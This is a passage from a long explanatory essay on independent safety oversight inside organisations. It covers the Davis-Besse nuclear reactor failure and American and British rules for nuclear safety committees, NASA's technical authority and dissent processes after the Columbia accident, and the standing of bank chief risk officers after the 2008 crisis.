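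FENOC's investigators identified the root cause as management's focus on production, combined with doing the minimum needed to satisfy regulators. Lew Myers, the company's chief operating officer, similarly said at a public meeting in August 2002 that staff often jumped to the first conclusion, which in many cases favoured production (NRC, *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Public Meeting*, 2002).

Fear of managers is only part of the explanation. In January 2002, two months before workers found the cavity, 81% of employees and contractors who answered a company survey agreed that they could challenge a management decision that was not cautious enough, and 92% felt free to approach managers about nuclear or quality concerns. By August, with the plant shut and its failings public, those figures had fallen to 70% and 80%. Only 39% then agreed that management cared more about finding and resolving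 such concerns than about cost and schedule, a question that was not in the January survey. As on the Deepwater Horizon, most people apparently felt able to object but did not recognise that there was a serious problem.

After the discovery, the company replaced senior managers and added a restart panel and a board to check engineering work. These changes did not quickly improve its analysis. The NRC later inspected how the company corrected problems and reported in a March 2004 summary that evaluations were inadequate and rested on "preconceived conclusions".

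The regulator had made similar mistakes. An NRC inspector stationed at the plant learned of the deposits in spring 2000 but did not tell his supervisor or follow up. The task force's recommendations, listed in the NRC's *Consolidated Recommendations*, included new guidance for inspectors on whether schedules were influencing the work done during shutdowns. The task force also wanted inspectors to assess long-unresolved problems and postponed modifications, because a committee that reviews proposed changes can easily miss such inaction.

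### The British committee

Condition 13 of the standard British nuclear site licence requires each operator to establish a nuclear safety committee and to tell the regulator when it intends to reject the committee's advice. The committee must have at least seven members, including at least one who is independent of the operator's activities. Five members must attend each meeting, including an independent member.

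ONR, the British regulator, has several ways to control the committee without joining it. The committee cannot start work until ONR has approved its terms of reference, and the operator must remove any member whose appointment ONR objects to. The committee may give advice only at a properly constituted meeting, according to the ONR guide to the condition, so a manager cannot gather support in private conversations and present it as the committee's view. The operator must send ONR a full record of every meeting, including any advice given, within 14 days, and must supply any papers that ONR specifies.

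If the operator intends to reject any part of the advice, it must notify ONR as soon as practicable and give its reasons. ONR may therefore learn of the dispute in time to use its own powers, which include stopping the plant.

An operator may handle urgent safety proposals without waiting for a full meeting, but it must agree the procedure for this in advance and have ONR approve it.

ONR still applies these controls closely. It assessed the committee's terms of reference, membership and previous operation at Sizewell C, a new plant in Suffolk, before approving the wording of the terms (ONR, 2025). In June 2026, it considered a request from the company building Hinkley Point C in Somerset to amend its committee's terms and its arrangements for urgent proposals (ONR, 2026). Both assessments cite the paragraphs of condition 13 that operators have worked under for years.

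The British rule on membership is weaker than the American one in that it guarantees only one independent member out of seven and allows the rest to be line managers, whereas ANSI N18.7 keeps the plant's operating staff in a minority. Because formal disagreements must be reported to the regulator, members may also settle them with management beforehand or soften their advice. The absence of a formal disagreement could therefore mean that management accepted a good argument or that colleagues avoided embarrassing one another, and the minutes may not show which.

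Condition 13 might not have helped much at Davis-Besse. Its duty to report rejected advice helps only when a committee has given advice, and FENOC's staff had mostly treated the warning signs as routine maintenance. A regulator who read several years of meeting records might still have noticed that nobody was discussing the leaks.

### Loosening the American rules

While Britain kept its committee rules in the site licence, the United States began moving its own out of the licence. Previously, even a small change could require a licence amendment. For example, one operator's 1991 request included revised wording on how much experience members of its offsite committee needed (NRC, 2017). Amendments took time for both operators and the regulator, and the industry argued that technical specifications should focus on conditions that directly affect safe reactor operation.

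In December 1995 the NRC issued Administrative Letter 95-06, which invited operators to move the committee rules into their quality assurance programmes. An operator can change such a programme without prior approval unless the change reduces commitments the NRC has accepted. The NRC considered this sufficient control, and a change as minor as a new job title does not seem to need a licence amendment. However, the operator first judges whether a change reduces a commitment, and the public loses the notice and the opportunity to request a hearing that come with an amendment.

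The NRC relaxed the procedure again in 1999. If the NRC has approved an exception for one plant, the operator of another may now adopt it without asking, provided the reasons for the approval also apply to its own plant. This saves the NRC from deciding the same question dozens of times. But one well-argued exception can also become normal practice across the industry without anyone deciding to weaken the rule.

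The industry next proposed removing the formal requirement for an offsite committee. The Nuclear Energy Institute, its trade association, made the proposal in Efficiency Bulletin 16-23, *Streamlined Use of Off-Site Review Committee*, as part of a campaign begun in late 2015 to cut the cost of running nuclear plants, which were struggling to compete with cheap gas. In the first of three phases, operators would remove the licensing requirement. In the later two, they would reduce the committee to what they needed to meet an objective on independent corporate oversight set by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The industry created INPO after Three Mile Island to evaluate its own plants.

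The Nuclear Energy Institute argued that this would let companies plan and target the committee's work better and give them an accurate picture of plant performance. The argument has some merit, because a committee whose rules make it spend its two meetings a year reading routine safety evaluations has less time for the plant's worst problems. Davis-Besse also had an offsite board, which did not prevent the failure there, so defenders of the old requirement cannot cite it as a success.

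The stronger objection is that INPO's objectives would be a weak replacement for the requirement. The NRC can enforce a commitment in a quality assurance programme, but it cannot penalise a company for falling short of an INPO objective, and INPO keeps its plant evaluations confidential. INPO did not catch the problem at Davis-Besse either. According to the NRC task force's notes, INPO had noticed the chronic leaks but not the acid on the lid, and its rating of the plant had slipped only from 1 to 2 in the preceding years, on a scale from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). Under the bulletin's plan, a company could shrink the committee during a period of good ratings, which is also when managers are most likely to overlook a slow decline.

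Some companies still value boards with outside members. Holtec International, which owns the Palisades plant in Michigan, describes a safety review board of senior experts and executives from inside and outside the operating organisation. The board reviews incidents, proposed design changes, safety culture and the correction of problems, and reports directly to senior executives. This remit is broader than approving a list of documents, and closer to what Davis-Besse needed. But a company can close a voluntary board when money is short.

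Internal safety review has not been prominent in recent American policy. The NRC's *The United States of America Tenth National Report*, published in May 2026, has seven headings for current safety and regulatory issues, including advanced reactors, higher power output and the restart of closed plants, but none for internal safety review. The larger change may come from an executive order of May 2025, in which President Trump told the NRC to revise its regulations and guidance wholesale. The order is broad enough to cover both Regulatory Guide 1.33 and Appendix B, including its clause on independence from cost and schedule.

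## NASA's independent technical authority after the Columbia accident

After the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003, investigators recommended that NASA transfer control of the shuttle's technical rules from the people who ran the shuttle programme to engineers with no responsibility for cost or schedule. This went further than the nuclear committees, which reviewed a plant manager's decisions but did not control the rules he worked under. NASA made the transfer in late 2004 and reorganised the arrangement in 2006. That summer, the head of NASA approved a shuttle launch although his chief engineer and his safety chief had both voted against it.

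Columbia broke up over Texas on 1 February 2003 while returning to Earth, killing its crew of seven. During launch, a suitcase-sized piece of insulating foam had fallen from the external fuel tank and made a hole in the left wing, which let in superheated air on re-entry. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) describes how managers had come to see foam as a maintenance problem after 22 years of foam strikes. Two flights before Columbia's last, foam had hit a booster rocket, and managers justified the next launch by restating older assessments. While Columbia was in orbit, the chair of its mission management team looked up that justification and called it "lousy" in an email.

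### One programme in charge of everything

The shuttle programme set the schedule, managed the budget, controlled the technical requirements and granted waivers from them. A manager who was running late could therefore relax the requirement causing the delay. The programme's list of critical items covered 5,396 hazards, and 4,222 of these involved parts whose failure would destroy a shuttle and kill its crew. Waivers covered 3,233 of those parts, and more than a third of the waivers had not been reviewed in ten years. NASA granted a waiver when it could not redesign or replace a part, so a waiver was not necessarily reckless, but there were too many accepted risks for any manager to keep in mind.

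Safety staff depended on the shuttle programme they were supposed to check. NASA's field centres employed them, but the programme bought their services, so the programme's budget determined how much safety work they did. The Return to Flight Task Group (2005), a panel NASA appointed to assess its response to the accident, reported that shuttle managers had approved about 99% of spending on shuttle safety staff. One official at the Johnson Space Center ran the centre's shuttle safety division, managed safety for the programme and represented headquarters at important reviews. Before each launch, he also organised an assessment for headquarters that covered his own work.

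NASA had received most of this advice before. After the shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, a presidential commission recommended a headquarters safety office with direct authority across the agency. NASA created the office but did not give it that authority. In 1990 congressional auditors advised NASA to fund safety staff centrally, but it did not do so. In 2002 a task force proposed giving an independent safety body one of three "keys" needed to certify a shuttle for flight, which would have allowed it to block any launch.

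Managers had told the Columbia Accident Investigation Board that any NASA employee could halt an operation at the first hint of trouble. This stop-work policy achieved no more than the one on the Deepwater Horizon. Engineers assessing the damage to Columbia asked for pictures of the wing, and managers refused because they saw no need for them. The engineers then had to prove that the shuttle was in danger without the pictures that could have shown it. Safety staff attended the meetings but said little. They lacked the money and staff to do their own analysis, so they would have been arguing against colleagues who knew more.

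### Submarines and rockets

The board looked for organisations that ran dangerous technology with few accidents. One was the US Navy, which started its SUBSAFE programme two months after the submarine Thresher sank in 1963, to make sure its submarines could keep water out and recover from flooding. A SUBSAFE programme manager who wants to depart from a requirement needs approval from both the organisation responsible for the requirement and a separate organisation that checks compliance. The Navy grants few waivers, and budget pressure has relatively little effect on the programme.

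The Navy's nuclear propulsion programme, Naval Reactors, makes the engineers who own the technical requirements responsible for safety, rather than a separate oversight office. Its director serves for at least eight years, longer than most of the people who might want a rule relaxed stay in their posts. Staff record the reason for every requirement. Leaders ask for minority opinions, and if nobody offers one, management must do the critical examination itself.

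A third model was the Aerospace Corporation, a federally funded research centre that checks Air Force rockets and confirms in a formal letter that each is ready for launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported a failure rate of 2.9% for these launches, compared with 14.6% for commercial ones. The board also noted that the nuclear navy had gone more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. These records do not isolate the effect of independence. The Air Force and commercial operators may have flown different rockets, and the navy has run many similar reactors for decades, so it can learn from routine operation in a way that NASA could not with a handful of shuttles.

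### Recommendation R7.5-1

The board's answer was recommendation R7.5-1, which called for an independent Technical Engineering Authority with at least eight duties.

| Duty | What it means in practice |
|---|---|
| Develop and maintain technical standards for the whole shuttle programme | Managers work to rules they did not write |
| Be the only body that can grant waivers from those standards | Managers must ask somebody else for permission to depart from a rule |
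| Analyse trends and risks, from single subsystems up to the whole enterprise | Somebody compares problems across flights |
| Own the failure analyses and the hazard reporting systems | Managers cannot downgrade a hazard on their own |
| Analyse hazards that involve several parts of the shuttle | Somebody asks what foam from the tank could do to the wing |
| Decide what is and is not an anomaly | Managers cannot label a surprise as normal |
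| Independently verify that the shuttle is ready to launch | Somebody outside the programme checks the case for flying |
| Approve the plan for recertifying the ageing shuttles | Managers cannot extend the fleet's life by themselves |

Headquarters was to fund the authority directly, and the authority was to have no responsibility for cost or schedule. A companion recommendation, R7.5-2, would have given the headquarters safety office its own funding and direct command of all shuttle safety staff.

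Sole control over waivers is the most powerful item in the table because it gives the authority something close to release power. If a shuttle does not meet a standard and the authority refuses a waiver, the programme must fix the shuttle or leave it on the ground. In an October 2003 question session (the Department of Energy published the transcript), a speaker argued that more detailed analysis of the foam might have revealed how serious the problem was. Having to ask somebody else for a waiver would have given managers a reason to do that analysis.

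The duty to define anomalies might have mattered as much. NASA's main problem database recorded foam strikes only when somebody had declared them in-flight anomalies, and on some flights nobody did, so the trend did not show in the database. The review committees at Davis-Besse had a similar problem because staff had classed the acid on the reactor lid as routine. An authority that decides what counts as an anomaly can raise a problem even when everyone in the programme has got used to it.

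The board was less clear about launch readiness. It recommended only that the authority verify readiness, and did not specify what should happen if the authority concluded that the shuttle was not ready and the head of NASA disagreed. Elsewhere in its report, the board wrote that an independent safety function should be able to shut down flight preparations, though it did not think this "third key" was a perfect solution.

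NASA had to produce only a plan for these changes before flying again. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board expected resistance and predicted that vigilance after the accident would fade. Since NASA answers only to the White House and Congress, the board left enforcement to them and asked for annual progress reports to Congress.

### The warrant system

NASA did not settle on a design for its independent technical authority until November 2004. The chief engineer became the Independent Technical Authority and delegated his powers to technical warrant holders, each a leading expert on a system or an engineering discipline. Each warrant holder owned the standards in that field and could change or waive them. Warrant holders had a budget separate from those of the programmes, and they relied on "trusted agents", engineers who represented them on working panels. NASA gave the authority to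 named individuals so that it would be clear who was responsible.

According to the Return to Flight Task Group, safety staff resisted the independent technical authority because it moved some standards and waiver powers from them to the engineers. The field centres resisted because they thought they could manage technical authority better than headquarters. The dispute delayed a major reorganisation until shortly before the planned return to flight, and people were confused about their roles. The Task Group judged the design fully consistent with the board's intent, but not all the warrant holders would be in place before the launch.

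NASA openly departed from the board's advice on the safety organisation. Safety directors at the centres still reported to their centre directors, because NASA wanted centre directors to keep some responsibility for safety. In exchange, the safety chief at headquarters gained a say in choosing, assessing and removing the safety directors. Centre directors and their safety directors could now suspend any operation at their centre. The share of safety funding that the shuttle programme approved fell from 99% to about 70%, and most of that 70% paid for contractors. NASA also planned to require the safety chief's agreement before approving a mission, which would apparently give the chief release power.

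NASA had already set up a separate Engineering and Safety Center to investigate technical concerns raised by anyone. In Government Executive's *Safety assessments released on four NASA projects* (2004), an official claims the center can stop a flight. It handled 49 requests in its first six months, at least two of them anonymous.

Seven members of the Task Group thought the overall verdict was too kind and published their own observations in the *NASA Return to Flight Task Group Final Report* (Crippen, Daniel and colleagues, 2005). They complained that managers kept setting launch dates a few months away, so engineers chose quick solutions throughout the two-and-a-half-year break. Teams built hardware before anyone had written down what it had to do. Ralph Roe of the Engineering and Safety Center formally asked for a pause to evaluate the computer models of falling debris, but managers ignored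 him, and his centre could not in practice force a delay.

Crippen and colleagues give examples of how a programme can get around an authority that controls waivers. Critics had often told the shuttle programme that it had too many waivers, and it became reluctant to add more. The fuel tank team recorded unfinished certification work in a "Verification Limitations Document" and explained that this would remove the need for waivers. The shuttle's specification prohibited any debris that would endanger the crew or vehicle. After 113 flights, managers considered a permanent waiver for the tank, then proposed writing an exception into the rule to avoid needing one. Crippen and colleagues also counted 11 definitions of "waiver" in the programme's documents.

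They also describe a hazard that the new system did not catch. Ice from the tank could critically damage the shuttle, but programme managers did not treat it as a critical hazard until Michael Griffin, NASA's new administrator, insisted. He postponed the launch so that engineers could fit a heater. When Discovery flew in July 2005, a one-pound piece of foam came off a part of the tank that NASA had left unchanged, but it missed the shuttle.

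### A simulated decline

NASA had meanwhile asked a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to help it find a way to tell whether the new authority was succeeding. The group included Nancy Leveson, the safety engineer whose criticism of vague duties to intervene appeared in the discussion of stop-work authority. In *Using System Dynamics for Safety and Risk Management in Complex Engineering Systems*, Dulac, Leveson and colleagues (2005) treated the organisation itself as the system that might fail, and analysed the hazard of poor engineering and management decisions that lead to an accident.

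They listed what the organisation had to do to prevent such decisions, such as basing them on good safety analysis and giving engineers a way to raise concerns. Next they assigned each requirement to the people responsible for it and looked for gaps and overlaps. They considered four ways the authority could fail:

- It approves something unsafe.
- It blocks something safe, and so loses support.
- It takes too long to decide.
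- It makes good decisions that have too little effect on the shuttle.

Applying these to each part of the organisation identified about 250 specific risks. To find out which mattered most, Dulac and colleagues built a computer model with nine linked parts, including launch rate, safety resources, staff skills and the authority's credibility. In the model, a run of successful launches raises expectations and makes safety look like a solved problem. Managers then move money elsewhere, and because accidents are rare, several years can pass before anyone sees the effect. The team ran the simulation 200 times, varying the assumptions about the authority by up to 30% in either direction.

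The authority's credibility rose quickly at first in every run. In more than three-quarters of the runs it stayed high for a long time, then fell as complacency set in and the quality of safety analysis declined, and levelled off with risk still low. In the other runs it collapsed. Problems arrived faster than the warrant holders could investigate them, so their work became less thorough, their fixes worked less well, and more problems came back. By the time managers responded to accidents by spending more on safety, the warrant holders had lost their influence and were issuing many waivers to keep the shuttle flying.

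A count of waivers would be a poor early warning because waivers piled up only once risk was already rising fast. The number of problems under investigation rose sooner. Dulac and colleagues also suggested watching whether the authority could still recruit the best engineers, because those engineers would know which jobs carried prestige. They considered it a design weakness that, although warrant holders had their own budget, the trusted agents also worked for the projects they were checking, and people outside the authority did much of the safety analysis.

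The model is useful for showing how early success can weaken the support that produced it, which matches what happened at NASA between Challenger and Columbia. The 75% figure is not a forecast of the authority's chance of success, because it depends on the assumptions the modellers chose. In one sample run, the first serious accident came around month 850, about seventy years into the simulation. NASA's technical authority programme also paid for part of the work.

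### Three authorities instead of one

NASA did not keep the warrant system long enough to test the prediction. In 2006 it replaced the warrants with three technical authorities, one each for engineering, safety and mission assurance, and health and medical matters. Engineering authority now runs from the administrator through the chief engineer and the field centre directors to a chief engineer assigned to each programme. Programme managers answer to a separate chain of command at headquarters. In 2007 NASA wrote this division into NPR 7120.5, its rules for managing space flight programmes.

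This was close to what the centres had wanted. It spread the work over many more engineers, which should make the bottleneck in the MIT simulations less likely. But a field centre needs programmes to keep its staff employed, so its director has some interest in the programmes' success. NASA kept the rule that programmes do not fund the people who hold technical authority over them. A programme manager formally accepts a safety risk, but needs the agreement of the relevant technical authority. Where lives are at stake, the people taking the risk must also consent.

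### The vote on Discovery

The first major test came in June 2006, at the flight readiness review for STS-121, the second shuttle mission after Columbia. NASA had removed the part of the external tank that shed a one-pound piece of foam in 2005. The tank still had 37 smaller pieces of foam, called ice-frost ramps, covering the brackets that hold pipes and cables to its outside. The largest piece known to have come off a ramp weighed 0.09 pounds, but computer models suggested that pieces of up to 0.2 pounds could break away and, in the worst case, destroy the shuttle. Engineers had tried a new ramp design, but a large chunk of it blew off in a wind tunnel.

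Engineers rated the hazard for STS-121 as probable and catastrophic, and no shuttle had previously been due to fly with a system in that category. Marshall Space Flight Center's safety panel recommended against flying, and a propulsion engineering group called the risk unacceptable, according to NASASpaceflight's *Dissent against STS-121 launch was widespread* (2006). Bryan O'Connor, the safety chief, and Chris Scolese, the chief engineer, refused to concur when they signed the certificate of flight readiness, but both added by hand that they did not object to the flight.

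O'Connor and Scolese explained that they feared for the shuttle, not the astronauts. If foam damaged Discovery on the way up, the crew could still reach the International Space Station and wait for a rescue. In *NASA Statement on Decision to Launch Shuttle Discovery* (2006), they maintained that NASA should redesign the ramps before flying, but described the agency as accepting the risk "with its eyes wide open".

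Harwood (2006) reported in *Officials tell reporters about 'no-go' shuttle launch votes* that O'Connor voted no partly to make sure the decision went to the top of the agency. A dissent would normally have led to a second review at that level, but Griffin had attended the first review and accepted the risk there, so O'Connor saw nobody left to appeal to. O'Connor said he "was not going to lie down in the flame trench" once the right person had taken responsibility.

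Griffin did not think the ramps belonged in the worst category, and he agreed that the crew had a safe refuge. The government planned to retire the shuttle in 2010, and NASA needed it to finish building the space station, so he did not think the agency had time to wait for new ramps. He admitted that he was risking the programme, since he would not want to continue it after another major accident.

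The two sides' views were closer than their votes. "Probable" meant that foam from the ramps would probably cause a catastrophe at some point in about 100 flights. If "probably" means a 50% chance and every flight carries the same risk, the risk is about 0.7% per flight and 11% over the roughly 17 flights NASA still planned. An administrator deciding about one launch and an engineer judging a design could accept the same estimate and still vote differently.

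The rescue plan was the weakest part of Griffin's case. The shuttle NASA was preparing for it would have had the same ramps, with no time to change them. O'Connor acknowledged that approving the rescue launch would be difficult, though he expected the emergency to make people think harder.

Discovery launched on 4 July and landed safely. That outcome is weak evidence of who was right, because with a 0.7% chance of failure, even a bad decision to launch would nearly always turn out well.

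The two officials had no veto, but they prevented the shuttle programme from accepting the risk on its own authority, as it had done with foam before Columbia. Griffin had to accept the risk himself and defend his reasons in public. Scolese told the Los Angeles Times that everybody had been free to express their views, which had not been true in 2003.

But Griffin had already made up his mind when the two officials voted against the launch. He had announced in April that Discovery would fly with the old ramps, as SpaceNews reported, and both had opposed him then too. If he had not attended the review, a separate hearing would at least have made him listen to the case again. The chief engineer and the safety chief both worked for Griffin, the administrator, so requiring the safety chief's concurrence could bind the shuttle programme but not him. NASA did not have to tell an outside regulator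 about the dispute, whereas a British nuclear operator must tell its regulator if it rejects its safety committee's advice.

### Formal dissent since then

NASA's programme rules now let anyone who disagrees with a decision either support it anyway, which is roughly what O'Connor and Scolese did, or register a formal dissent. In a formal dissent, the two sides write down the facts they agree on, their positions and their recommendations, and send the document to the next level of management in each chain of command. The dissent can go all the way to the administrator. The manager should wait for the outcome where possible, but may proceed without it after telling more senior managers and technical authorities. Formal dissent is therefore a strong advisory power, because it forces someone more senior to answer, but it does not stop the work.

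In 2024 NASA chose the cautious option in a case that somewhat resembled Columbia. Boeing's Starliner capsule lost several thrusters as it carried two astronauts to the space station. Boeing argued that the capsule could bring them home safely, but NASA's engineers could not predict how the thrusters would behave, and in August the agency decided to return it empty. Uncertainty was enough to keep the crew off the vehicle, whereas in 2003 engineers had needed to prove that Columbia was in danger. NASA also had more than two months to debate the decision because the astronauts could stay on the station.

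A year later some staff feared that NASA was about to weaken the system. In July 2025 more than 280 current and former employees, including at least four astronauts, signed a protest letter called the Voyager Declaration, according to Scientific American. Most of the letter concerned budget and staff cuts, but it also objected to changes in technical authority. KVIA traced this objection to a June town hall meeting where NASA executives discussed plans for the system. A NASA spokeswoman replied that any reductions would protect safety-critical roles (Chang, 2025, *Hundreds of NASA Employees, Past and Present, Sign Letter of Formal Dissent*). Her reply addressed safety staffing but not how much authority those staff would have.

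In February 2026 NASA published its investigation of the crewed Starliner flight. It classified the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category, and criticised leadership and decision-making as well as the hardware. Thrusters had also failed on an uncrewed test flight in 2022, and NASA, with the technical authorities taking part, had approved the crewed flight without fully establishing the cause.

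## Bank chief risk officers after the 2008 financial crisis

A bank's chief risk officer (CRO) heads the department that measures how much the bank could lose and checks that its traders and lenders stay within limits. Banks make money by taking risks, so the CRO's job is to keep the total risk at a level the bank can survive, whereas NASA's engineers could treat a hazard as something to remove. In good years, a CRO who does this well will usually make the bank less profitable than rivals that take more risk.

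Before 2008, the vast majority of banks had only a head of risk rather than a chief risk officer (CRO). The head of risk usually reported to the finance chief and had no say in strategy, according to *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012). Lehman Brothers, the American investment bank whose collapse in September 2008 turned a credit crunch into a global panic, did have a CRO.

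### Lehman's limits

Lehman set a limit called its risk appetite, the amount it was prepared to lose in a year. Its risk department regularly compared the firm's positions with this limit. Anton Valukas, the court-appointed bankruptcy examiner, reported in 2010 that Lehman raised the limit three times between December 2006 and December 2007, from $2.3 billion to $4 billion. For part of 2007 it also left some of its largest commitments out of the calculation. Its stress tests, which estimate losses in a severe downturn, excluded its commercial property and private equity investments, although these were among its biggest risks.

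Madelyn Antoncic, Lehman's chief risk officer, saw that the firm was taking on more risk, and she objected to the growth in its lending for company takeovers. But she had only advisory power, and senior executives treated risk limits as guidelines they could exceed. Late in 2007 Lehman moved her to another job and replaced her with its finance chief, who had less experience in risk management. The board's finance and risk committee met only twice that year, so the directors had few chances to question either of them about risk.

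Valukas concluded that Lehman's creditors had no good legal claim against its executives for exceeding the firm's risk limits, because the firm had set the limits itself and raising them was a business judgement. NASA's shuttle managers had considered a similar change to their rule on debris. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which supervised Lehman under a voluntary programme, knew that the firm was over its limits and did not make it comply.

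### What the new rules require

After the crisis, regulators tried to make chief risk officers (CROs) harder to ignore or remove. The Basel Committee, where central banks and bank supervisors agree on common standards, published governance principles in 2015 under which a CRO should have no responsibility for any revenue-earning business and should not double as finance chief or chief auditor. The board or its risk committee should approve the CRO's pay and budget. If the bank removes its CRO, it should disclose this publicly and discuss the reasons with its supervisor.

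The Basel principles are not law, but in the European Union, Article 76(5) of the 2013 capital requirements directive made some of the same ideas binding through national legislation. In the United States, the Federal Reserve's Regulation YY applies to the parent companies of large banks. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises nationally chartered banks, has separate guidelines known as heightened standards. These began in 2010 as a supervisory programme called "heightened expectations", which the agency turned into formal guidelines in 2014 (OCC, 2025).

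| | Basel principles | EU Article 76(5) | Regulation YY | OCC heightened standards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank | Senior executive with no other operating role | Independent senior manager with distinct responsibility for risk | Must have experience of large, complex firms | One level below the chief executive |
| Reporting line | To the board or its risk committee, though formal lines may vary | To the supervisory board directly where necessary | To both the risk committee and the chief executive | Normally to the chief executive |
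| Board access | Direct, including meetings without executives | Direct where necessary | Through the reporting line to the risk committee | Unrestricted |
| Dismissal | Needs approval from the board or risk committee | Needs the supervisory board's prior approval | Not covered | Needs approval from the board or risk committee |
| Veto over business decisions | None | None | None | None |

The supervisory board in the EU column is the part of a bank's leadership that oversees its executives. It is a separate body in some countries and consists of the non-executive directors in others.

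The protection against dismissal is probably the most valuable item in the table. If it had applied at Lehman, the chief executive would have had to explain to the directors why he wanted a different CRO. They might well have agreed with him, but they would have learned about the disagreement. Regulation YY lacks this protection, although it requires pay arrangements consistent with an objective assessment of risk.

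None of these rules gives the CRO a veto. The European Banking Authority, which writes guidance on the EU rules, allows a bank to create one for decisions below board level, such as a large loan or a new limit. The bank must define what the veto covers and how managers can appeal. Most of the CRO's formal power comes from risk limits. Under Regulation YY, the CRO oversees the setting of limits across the company and monitors whether the business complies with them, which resembles NASA's control over standards. But the limits have to fit the bank's risk appetite, which the board approves and can raise.

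Under the OCC's guidelines, the risk department should tell the board about significant cases in which it and the business assess a risk differently, or in which the chief executive is not following the bank's own risk framework. This duty is useful because it makes reporting such cases part of the CRO's job. It covers only reports to the board, however, whereas at a British nuclear site the regulator would have to be told.

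### Personal approval and responsibility in Britain

Under Britain's Senior Managers Regime, which has applied to banks since March 2016, a bank cannot appoint a chief risk officer (CRO) until the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority have approved the person. The bank must submit a statement of the CRO's responsibilities. If the bank then breaks a rule in one of those areas, the regulators can penalise the CRO personally for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it.

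Personal responsibility gives the CRO a strong reason to refuse a chief executive who wants a risk limit raised, since no bonus is likely to make up for a fine and the end of a career. It also gives the CRO a reason to write memos that will look good later, whether or not they help stop a bad trade.

The regime also makes a non-executive director, normally the chair of the board's risk committee, personally responsible for safeguarding the risk department's independence. This is unusual. Rules elsewhere require independence, but if it slowly disappears, it can be hard to say who allowed it.

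### Did banks with stronger risk officers do better?

Aebi and colleagues tested whether the CRO's position mattered in the crisis. They compared how 372 American banks were governed in 2006 with how their share prices changed from July 2007 to December 2008. The average bank lost 38% of its market value. They adjusted for differences in size, capital, funding, lending and earlier share performance, among other things.

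About 13% of the banks had a chief risk officer (CRO) on the executive board, and their share returns were no better than those of other banks. Whether the CRO reported to the board or the chief executive seemed to matter a great deal, but only 85 of the larger banks published enough information to test this. The CRO reported to the board at seven of these banks and to the chief executive at six, while the other 72 fell into neither group.

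| Difference from otherwise similar banks, in percentage points | CRO reported to the board | CRO reported to the chief executive |
|---|---|---|
| Share return, July 2007 to December 2008 | +24 | −28 |
| Return on equity, 2007 and 2008 combined | +9.5 | −17 |
| Share return, also adjusting for performance in the 1998 crisis | +29 | −32 |

The estimated effects of whom the chief risk officer (CRO) reported to are very large. The average bank among the 85 lost 26% of its value, so shares worth $100 in July 2007 were worth about $74 at the end of 2008. For an otherwise average bank, the estimates imply about $98 if the CRO reported to the board and $46 if the CRO reported to the chief executive. All six CROs who reported to the chief executive also sat on the executive board, so they had seniority without a separate route to the directors.

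The differences are statistically significant, but 13 banks are a weak basis for a general rule about reporting lines. If one bank in the group of seven had lost another 70% of its starting value, the group's average would have dropped by 10 points.

Banks with a risk committee did worse, after adjustment, unless the committee met often. In the main estimates, having a committee was associated with a share return about 31 points lower, and each yearly meeting with a return about 5 points higher, so a committee needed six or seven meetings a year to break even. The average committee met about four times. The break-even point is only approximate, but Lehman's committee, with two meetings, fits the pattern.

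In a study summarised by Aebi and colleagues, Ellul and Yerramilli scored 74 large American bank holding companies on a risk management index built from five measures, including whether the CRO was on the executive board and other signs of the CRO's power. Companies with high scores in 2006 held fewer of the mortgage securities that later collapsed, traded fewer derivatives off their balance sheets and had a smaller share of bad loans. Their shares also had less downside risk and a better return for the risk taken during 2007 and 2008. These findings suggest a plausible way for a strong risk department to reduce losses, and the index does not depend on a handful of banks with an unusual reporting line. The findings are slightly at odds with the finding that a seat on the executive board made no difference to share returns, though the index combines that seat with other measures.

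Both results could arise even if CROs had no influence. Suppose a bank's founding family hates debt and remembers the last crash. The bank will probably lend carefully, and it will probably also appoint a strong CRO and invite her to board meetings. A rival that wants to grow quickly will take more risk and choose a CRO who is less likely to get in the way. A researcher who compares the two banks after the next crash will find that the one with the stronger CRO lost less, even though swapping the CROs might have changed nothing.

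Aebi and colleagues acknowledge that they had no valid way to separate these explanations statistically. They measured governance before the crisis, so banks could not have changed their reporting lines in response to its losses, but a cautious culture would also have predated the crisis. Their best partial answer is to adjust for performance in 1998. Banks that did badly in that year's market turmoil tended to do badly again ten years later, which suggests that attitudes to risk persist. The reporting-line result held after this adjustment, but the comparison used only 75 banks, and among them performance in 1998 did not predict much.

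A CRO who reports directly to the board will get a hearing, but the directors may not be sympathetic. Banks with more independent directors, who are supposed to protect a company from its managers, had if anything lower returns in the crisis. Other research that Aebi and colleagues cite found that banks with more shareholder-friendly boards also did worse, perhaps because directors had pressed managers to take profitable risks. Aebi and colleagues recommend putting the CRO on the same level as the chief executive, with both reporting to the board, and concede that this may cost a bank some profit in normal years.

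### Archegos and Silicon Valley Bank

Two large failures since the reforms suggest limits to what a well-placed CRO can fix. In March 2021 Credit Suisse lost about $5.5 billion when a client, the investment firm Archegos, could not pay its debts. Archegos had used swaps, contracts under which the bank bought shares and passed the gains and losses on to the client. Archegos had to leave a deposit, called margin, to cover possible losses. In 2019 Credit Suisse agreed to accept margin of only about 7.5% on the swaps, so a larger fall in share prices could leave the bank exposed.

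The law firm Paul, Weiss investigated for Credit Suisse's board and published its report in July 2021. Archegos had been far over its exposure limits for long periods, and risk staff had noticed. A committee that oversaw large clients discussed Archegos in September 2020 and not again until March 2021. The contract allowed Credit Suisse to demand more margin at three days' notice, but the business side kept negotiating with the client. In the weeks before the default, the bank returned money to Archegos as share prices rose. Paul, Weiss found no fraud. It blamed a business that wanted to keep its client and a risk department that lacked the experience and standing to insist that it act.

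Credit Suisse had a CRO on its executive board, as well as risk limits, reports and committees. The limits flagged the bank's exposure to Archegos, but exceeding them had no automatic consequence. If a breach had blocked new trades until a senior executive approved them in writing, either Archegos's positions at the bank would have stopped growing or a named executive would have had to accept the risk. The CRO left the month after Archegos defaulted, which suggests that it is easier to hold a CRO accountable after a loss than to give one the authority to prevent it.

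Silicon Valley Bank had no chief risk officer for about eight months of 2022, even though Regulation YY required one. The previous officer stopped doing the job in April, and a successor started around the turn of the year. During those months interest rates rose sharply and the value of the bank's long-term bonds fell. On 9 March 2023 customers withdrew $42 billion, and regulators closed the bank the next morning.

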